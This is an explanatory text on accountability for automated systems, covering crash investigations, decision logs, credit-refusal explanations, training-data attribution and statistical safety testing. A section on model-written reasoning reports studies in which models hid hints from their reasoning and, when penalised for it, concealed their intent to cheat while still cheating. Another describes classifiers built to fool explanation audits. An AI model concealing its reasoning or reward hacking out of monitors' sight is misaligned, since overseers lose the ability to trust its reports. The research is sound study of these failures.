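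The trail covers what firms do in the market, so it would have shown Knight Capital's 4 million trades but not the old code on its eighth server. EU order records also cover part of what happens inside the firm, because they identify the algorithm that made each decision.

Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period (Articles 19 and 26). Only for remote biometric identification does the Act list specific log contents, such as the input data behind each match. Makers of other systems have to decide which events are relevant. Six months is short for a mortgage, which a borrower may dispute years later, although banks must also follow the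 record-keeping rules in financial law.

For a language-model agent, the useful record is the full chain of inputs and actions. Suppose a hospital's agent drafts a prescription with the wrong dose:

| Stored item | What it can explain |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether a supplier's update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Standing instructions and the doctor's request | Whether an instruction was missing or contradicted another |
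| Retrieved documents | Whether the agent read an outdated dosing guideline |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether it opened the wrong patient's file or received an error message |
| Draft, final version and the doctor's edits | Whether the doctor could have caught the mistake |

The hospital has to store the guideline's text as well as a link, because someone may later replace the document behind the link. Such a log contains a lot of patient data, so it also needs strict access controls.

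### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is weak evidence if the company it might embarrass can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a code of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. The system calculates each entry's code from its own text and the previous entry's code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

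Here rᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its code, and ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. If someone alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, that entry's code no longer matches its text. Correcting the code makes the next one wrong, so the forger has to recalculate all 601 codes from entry 400 onwards.

A computer can recalculate the chain in a fraction of a second, so the chain protects the log only if someone outside the company holds a copy of a later code. A hospital could send its latest code to an insurer every night. If anyone then changed, deleted, inserted or reordered earlier entries, the recalculated chain would not match the insurer's copy. Changes to entries made since the last code was sent would go undetected. The chain also cannot show that an entry was false when the system wrote it, or that the system never recorded an event.

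Investigators may be unable to reproduce a language model's answer even with a complete, unaltered log. Most products choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by the model's "temperature". A temperature of zero removes this deliberate randomness, but small differences remain because computers round numbers as they add them. The order of addition can therefore slightly change a total, and on a shared server that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

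Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent an open model the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different answers. When they rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually cannot make that change, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version it used. The log therefore has to include the original outputs. Investigators should also replay a request many times before concluding that a failure does not recur.

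### From timeline to cause: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how investigators use a record to identify a set of causes.

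The investigators began with a timeline. Uber supplied its system's data and a playback of what the sensors had registered. Volvo's control modules had separately saved 8 to 15 seconds of data, and the investigators checked that the two sources agreed on the car's movements.

| Seconds before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
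| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object that the system expects to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", and the predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It changes back to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it |
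| 1.2 | It changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The timeline shows that the system tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds, so the sensors had not missed her. But each time the system changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

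The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes of the trip. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for five of the trip's last six seconds, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout.

The forward-facing video was misleading about whether a driver could have avoided the woman. She appears in it only about two seconds before the impact. When police repeated the approach at the same time of night, with an officer in similar dark clothes holding a bicycle, the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

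A timeline lists what preceded a crash but does not show what caused it. To find the causes, investigators estimate whether the crash would still have happened if one factor had been different. The easiest factor to test here is the operator's attention. When the radar first detected the woman, she was about 107 metres away and in plain view. At 44 mph, an operator who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have needed about 71 metres to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

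Volvo tested whether the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have prevented the crash. It ran 20 simulations with the braking active, varying the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the margin is large.

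The effect of Uber's one-second pause in braking is less clear. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Its software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit the woman at a little over 30 mph without the pause, and at a little over 20 mph if braking had also built up by 20 m/s² each second, the rate Uber adopted after the crash. Removing the pause would therefore have helped much more if braking had also built up faster.

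According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this newer version would have recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The newer version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and no longer paused before braking, but it also contained other changes. Because Uber tested all these changes together, the result supports the new version as a whole but doesn't show which change was necessary. A replay like this is also exact only until the simulated car brakes, because the recorded data come from a car that kept going.

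Several changes could each have saved the woman's life, so no engineering test can single out one cause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. Further factors were the woman's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

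The organisational causes are the most useful for preventing another death. The operator had completed that route 73 times with the system driving, and on the night of the crash looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. A replacement would have faced the same monotony. Uber's division had no safety department or formal safety plan. It said that managers spot-checked the operators' videos but could not document how often. It had also accepted that Volvo's emergency braking had to be disabled, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, it changed the frequency of its own radars, and the two systems then worked together.

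### When regulators see only part of the record

The NTSB could build its timeline because Uber handed over the data. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company had video of the whole event, but regulators did not get a full account. The California DMV said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the car's first stop and had not mentioned that the car then tried to pull over. Cruise said it had played the full video.

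Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but internet problems had interfered. The staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, so they did not describe it, although more than 100 employees knew about it.

The missing seconds of footage showed that the robotaxi's software had injured the woman further, whereas without them the human driver who first hit her appeared to be the main cause. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Regulators would have depended less on Cruise's judgment if they had received the raw footage automatically.

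### A fix as a test of the diagnosis

Fixing the diagnosed cause of a failure tests the diagnosis, because if it is correct, the failure should stop. Waymo's school-bus recall was such a test. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Waymo told NHTSA that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November.

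The violations continued after the fix. The Austin incident of January 2026, in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, came eight weeks later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

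Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix. This is strong evidence that the fix did not remove every cause, but weak evidence that it achieved nothing. Schools were open for about three months between the faulty release and the fix, and for roughly eight months between the fix and NHTSA's query. Even if the fix had halved the rate of violations, most of them could still have come after it. The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be more informative, but outsiders cannot calculate it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

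In the January case, the car had already stopped, so a software fix such as better bus detection might not have prevented what followed. Better training for remote assistants, or a rule that a second assistant must confirm the answer, might have prevented it.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating at times when students were getting on and off buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to the company. Waymo could have done this without knowing the cause of the failures. The car in the January incident passed a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. The NTSB's separate investigation may explain more, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

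### Finding the faulty step in an agent's work

Companies often divide a task among several language-model agents, so that one plans, another searches for information and a third writes the result. Suppose the search agent reads the wrong year's accounts at step 4 and the writing agent recommends an unsuitable loan at step 30. The log contains the whole sequence, but a reviewer may blame step 30 because that is where the error becomes obvious.

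*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is the same kind of counterfactual test as in Tempe. The researchers' benchmark, Who and When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The researchers asked language models to find both. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

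Later methods make the counterfactual explicit. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues had a model infer why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method identified the step that caused the failure in 47% of the benchmark's logs from automatically built systems and 29% of those from hand-designed systems. This is a large improvement, but the method is still wrong more often than not.

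A prediction about a corrected run can also be wrong. *DoVer* (2025), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, changes the suspected step and reruns the task from there. This turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. Because agents behave partly at random, a company using such a method should also rerun the task without the correction. If the original version succeeds in eight of ten new attempts, one success after a correction is little evidence that the correction worked. Some steps, such as sending a payment, have real effects, so the rerun needs a simulated copy of the bank's systems.

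### From cause to liability

US law separates accident investigations, which look for causes to prevent further accidents, from lawsuits, which decide who should pay for the harm. The NTSB does not assign blame, and neither side in a lawsuit over an accident may use the NTSB's report on it as evidence. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the woman's relatives within weeks, so no jury considered the company's share of the responsibility. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

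In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the responsibility for a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

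The family sued in April 2021, almost two years after the crash. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then. Tesla had the data but told the plaintiffs that it did not. After a crash, a Tesla compiles video and other vehicle data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that Tesla searched for the snapshot under two identifiers, did not find it and concluded that the car had never sent it. In 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot, along with proof that Tesla had received it.

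Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a data snapshot to Tesla moments after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone had probably also acted to delete the copy on the company's central database. According to Electrek (2025), the police investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer had told him what to write when requesting the crash data, and the resulting letter did not ask for the snapshot. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of a deliberate cover-up, while its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent but made Tesla pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data.

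Both sides used the recovered data, which showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had planned a path straight through them. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds, which is too little time to stop, but an attentive driver could have noticed the stop sign and flashing red light much earlier. Both arguments can be true, since a crash can have more than one cause.

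Data can also suggest that the driver was the main cause of a crash. In a later Texas case, the NTSB found that a man whose Tesla killed a woman in her home had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The *Benavides* claim also depended on the system's limits of applicability. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that represents defendants, explains that the court let the jury consider two tests for a design defect: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Under the first, jurors could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on in conditions for which Tesla had not designed it. Stricter limits on where it would operate were a possible safer alternative. A written warning may therefore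 not protect a manufacturer whose software could have enforced the limit.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, a judgment about fault that no simulation could have measured. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

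Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber argues that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt non-standard features. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the total from about $243 million to $170 million.

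## Explaining a single decision

Accident investigators can spend a year on one crash, but a bank that refuses hundreds of applicants a day needs a computer to produce its explanations. The usual tool is feature attribution, which divides a single model output among the model's inputs.

### Dividing a refusal between two features

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings when the members' contributions depend on one another. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to machine learning by treating a model's features as the team. The Shapley value of feature i is

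φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of the other features.

Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values, such as those of a typical applicant. The term in square brackets is the change in the output when feature i switches from the baseline to the applicant's value. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the features could switch.

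Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default using only income and missed payments, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 9%. One applicant earns $28,000 and missed three payments last year, while a typical applicant earns $50,000 and missed none.

| Income | Missed payments | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | 4% |
| $28,000 | 0 | 7% |
| $50,000 | 3 | 10% |
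| $28,000 | 3 | 19% |

Income adds 3 percentage points if it switches first (from 4% to 7%) and 9 if it switches second (from 10% to 19%), so its Shapley value is the average, 6 points. Missed payments add 6 points if they switch first and 12 if they switch second, so their value is 9. The two values add up to 15 points, the gap between the typical applicant's 4% and this applicant's 19%. The lender can therefore give missed payments as the first reason for the refusal and income as the second.

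With two features, the model has to run four times, once for each combination of features. Each further feature doubles the number of combinations, and 30 features give more than a billion. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations or uses a shortcut that works for one type of model.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying only that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not enough.

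The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored, even if a factor, such as the age of a car, would puzzle an applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary sets no maximum but says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Four reasons suit a scorecard with ten factors better than a model with several hundred, where the top four may account for only a small part of the refusal.

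On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on lenders' use of AI (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The first, from 2022, warned lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The second told them not to pick reasons from the regulator's sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column by the head of a risk-management company (Liput, 2026), describes a new circular from May 2026 with much the same message as the first, but this account is unconfirmed.

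The duty does not depend on the circulars, because the regulation itself imposes it and makes no exception for complex models. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* (2026) lists changes to other subjects: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. Enforcement is a separate concern. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by the advocacy group Better Markets about AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group says the guidance does not address the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons.

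From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further than the federal rule. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

Under European law, an explanation of an automated decision must cover the method as well as the factors. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information showing a very good credit standing, which could not explain the refusal. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case (C-203/22) that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually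 applied" to their data.

The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court decided that a company must disclose the alleged secrets to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national law cannot set a general rule that trade secrecy takes priority.

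The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The same court had ruled in 2023 that even a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### One refusal, two sets of reasons

Under the US commentary, a lender can choose reasons from a credit score by comparing the applicant with either everyone who applied or those who only just passed. For a simple scorecard that adds up points, the first method gives exactly the Shapley values measured from the average applicant. Lenders with more complicated models have to show that their results are "substantially similar".

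The choice of baseline can change which reason ranks first. Suppose the people who only just pass at the lender above typically earn $50,000 and have missed two payments, which gives them a risk of 8%. With two missed payments and the applicant's income of $28,000, the model estimates a risk of 15%. Income now adds 7 points if it switches first and 9 if it switches second, an average of 8. Missed payments add 2 or 4, an average of 3. The order of the reasons has reversed, although the applicant, the model and the refusal are the same.

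The applicant cannot work out from either ranking what to do. Income comes first in the second ranking, but raising it to $50,000 would still leave the risk at 10%, too high for a loan. With the same income and no missed payments, the risk would have been 7%, and the lender would have approved the application. The kind of explanation that the EU court suggested would give the applicant this information directly.

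Other attribution methods can give different answers. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour for inputs close to the applicant's, and gradient methods measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most and even about whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work. The methods answer slightly different questions, so a disagreement does not prove that one of them is faulty. But a lender that can choose a method after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the least embarrassing reason.

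Developers can also deliberately build a model that produces misleading explanations. Shapley values and LIME both run the model on artificial combinations of features, some of which no real applicant would have. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that recognised such combinations. The classifiers discriminated by race on real cases but not on artificial ones, so the explanations often pointed to a harmless feature. An auditor with access only to the lender's explanation tool could miss this discrimination, but would find it if able to test the model on real applications with only race changed.

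Even an accurate attribution shows only what influenced the model's decision, which may differ from what influences the real outcome. If a model has learned that people with a certain email provider default more often, the attribution may correctly list the provider among the reasons for refusing a loan, although changing providers would not make anyone more likely to repay.

### Tracing an output to training data

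Feature attribution shows which parts of an input affected the output, but not which training examples did. If a program misses a tumour because someone labelled similar scans wrongly, the developer needs to find those scans in the training data. The developer could remove one training example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but cannot do this for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them from statistics to modern machine learning.

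The estimate for removing one of n training examples is

change in output ≈ (1/n) × a′H⁻¹b.

The list a shows how the output responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The list b shows how the model's error on the training example responds to the same changes. The table H describes how the average training error curves around the current parameters, and it converts b into how far the parameters would move if the example were removed from training.

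Suppose a model with one parameter predicts the cost of a car repair as the average of 100 past repairs, which is $500, and one of those repairs cost $1,500. If the training error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual cost, a and H are both 1 and b is 500 − 1,500 = −1,000. The formula predicts that removing the $1,500 repair would lower the estimate by $10, and the actual drop is $10.10.

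The approximation is very accurate here because the error curve has a simple shape and one example changes little. Both are less true of a neural network, which can also be too large for this method. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced H with a much more compact approximation and applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a training text's influence often fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the question.

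It is harder to establish whether the method finds the right texts. *Under the Influence* (2026) is the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for language model pretraining. The researchers trained models and checked whether the highest-scoring texts had the property they were looking for. On average the texts were relevant, but some lacked the property and instead shared a feature that often occurs with it. If a clinical assistant gives a wrong dose, for example, the highest-scoring texts might be about the same drug without containing the mistake. The results also varied with model size and the version of the method.

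Retraining remains the most convincing check. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time, or nearly eight months on a single processor, to validate its attributions this way. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing training examples or giving them more weight.

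These weaknesses matter most when money or blame depends on the answer, for example if a publisher claims that its articles shaped a product's output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the desired claim and ignore the others. The standard can be lower for finding mislabelled scans, because a doctor can check the 50 highest-scoring images and correct any wrong labels. A poor ranking then wastes only the doctor's time. The developer has to arrange this check, since a hospital that buys the program rarely has the training data.

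### When the model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also an output of the model and can omit what drove the answer, so it may not explain the decision, even though reading it looks easier than other methods.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, but a hospital can run the same test on a current one. It could add a colleague's suspected diagnosis to case notes, count how often the answer changes,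 and check whether the written reasoning in those cases mentions the suggestion.

Training can make such omissions worse. In an OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its reasoning about coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about the intention but often still cheated. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar effect. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model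 by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Baker and colleagues also advise against strong training pressure on it.

A well-meaning bank could train a lending assistant never to write about an applicant's neighbourhood, and the assistant might stop mentioning the neighbourhood but go on using it. Written reasoning is still worth keeping, because a shortcut that appears there is real evidence of a problem. Finding no shortcut is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, and a refusal letter based on that reasoning may omit the reasons the law requires.

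### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that developers should use models whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be as complicated as the black box, so any simpler one must sometimes be wrong. Shapley values partly escape this objection because they are exact for a given baseline. But they leave out what the applicant could have changed, as the refused loan shows.

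Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data such as credit histories. In one of her examples, a rule list that uses only a defendant's age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted re-arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that may draw on more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition based on home-equity loans, Rudin's team built a readable model that performed about as well as the best black-box models the team tried.

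Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found similar evidence in medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, they predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their readable model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 85% for a random forest, a common black box. The readable model's graphs also showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma had survived more often because the hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, some of them could have died.

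Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the opposite priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because trials and experience had shown that it did. In London's view, medicine should likewise require AI to be carefully validated for a stated use. If a black box detects more cancers than a readable model, insisting on the readable one would lead to more deaths.

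The asthma case shows where the two positions conflict. The dangerous rule would have scored well in a test on held-back records from the same hospitals, because the asthma patients in those records had received the same intensive care. Only reading the model, or running a trial in which its predictions guided care, would have exposed the problem, and the trial might have harmed patients first. London's comparison with aspirin is therefore a much stronger argument for black boxes that have been through trials in real use than for those that have only scored well on old data.

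Readability also helps less than one might expect once a model is in use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. Readable models are therefore most likely to help the specialists who check them before release, rather than a loan officer with a queue of applicants.

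For ordinary loans, the evidence supports Rudin's case for readable models. They are nearly as accurate as black boxes, and the law requires lenders to give reasons anyway, so a lender that prefers a black box should have to show what applicants gain from it. A short table of points cannot replace a neural network for scans or free text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a doctor may not see why the network rates two patches of tissue as similar.

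Some products can use both kinds of model. A language model could read an applicant's payslips and enter the income in a form. A person or an ordinary program could then check the figure, and a readable scorecard could make the decision. The reasons for a refusal would then come from the scorecard. If the language model had misread a payslip, the applicant could see the wrong income and correct it.

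## How much testing or proof a safety claim needs

A claim of the form Pr(F | D) ≤ r is about how often a system fails, which an explanation of a single decision, such as one refused loan, does not show. The obvious way to support the claim is to run the system many times and count the failures. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how small r is.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a program fails on a proportion p of cases, and a hospital tests it on n independent cases chosen at random from those it will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the hospital can rule out every value of p that would have made such a result less than 5% likely. The highest value left solves

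(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the hospital can claim a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test: a program that fails on more than 1% of cases would pass it less than 5% of the time.

Many tests of language models are too small for the conclusions people draw from them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, that model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets in the review has 2,100.

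Each failure raises the number of cases needed:

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Cases needed to claim "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 630 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | about 915 |

A looser claim needs far fewer tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on control software trained by reinforcement learning, reports that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests if none fail and 77 if one fails.

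The imaginary note-drafting product described earlier made four errors in 20,000 notes. The upper limit on its error rate is 9.2/20,000, or about 1 in 2,200, so the maker's claim of "at most 1 in 2,000" holds. Pieces Technologies advertised fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000. If the unit was a note, supporting that figure would take about 300,000 notes with no severe hallucinations.

Testers also have to fix the number of cases in advance. Suppose a maker plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and then runs another 174 to reach the 473 required when one failure is allowed. A product with a true failure rate of exactly 1% now has two opportunities to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

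The rule of three applies only if the cases are independent and someone notices every failure. The hospital learns much less from ten X-rays from each of 30 patients than from one X-ray from each of 300. If the reviewing doctor catches only 80% of the program's errors, the upper limit on its error rate after 300 cases with no detected errors is 1.25%. The failure rate also depends on whether steps or whole tasks are counted. An agent with an independent 1% chance of failing at each step will fail at least once in about 40% of 50-step tasks.

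### Deaths per mile

Fatal crashes are so rare that the same arithmetic requires a very large number of test miles. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than this. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

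A fleet the size of Waymo's, with 4,488 vehicles, could cover that distance in 102 days at the same pace. But it would be driving in public service, so passengers and other road users would bear the risk the test was supposed to rule out.

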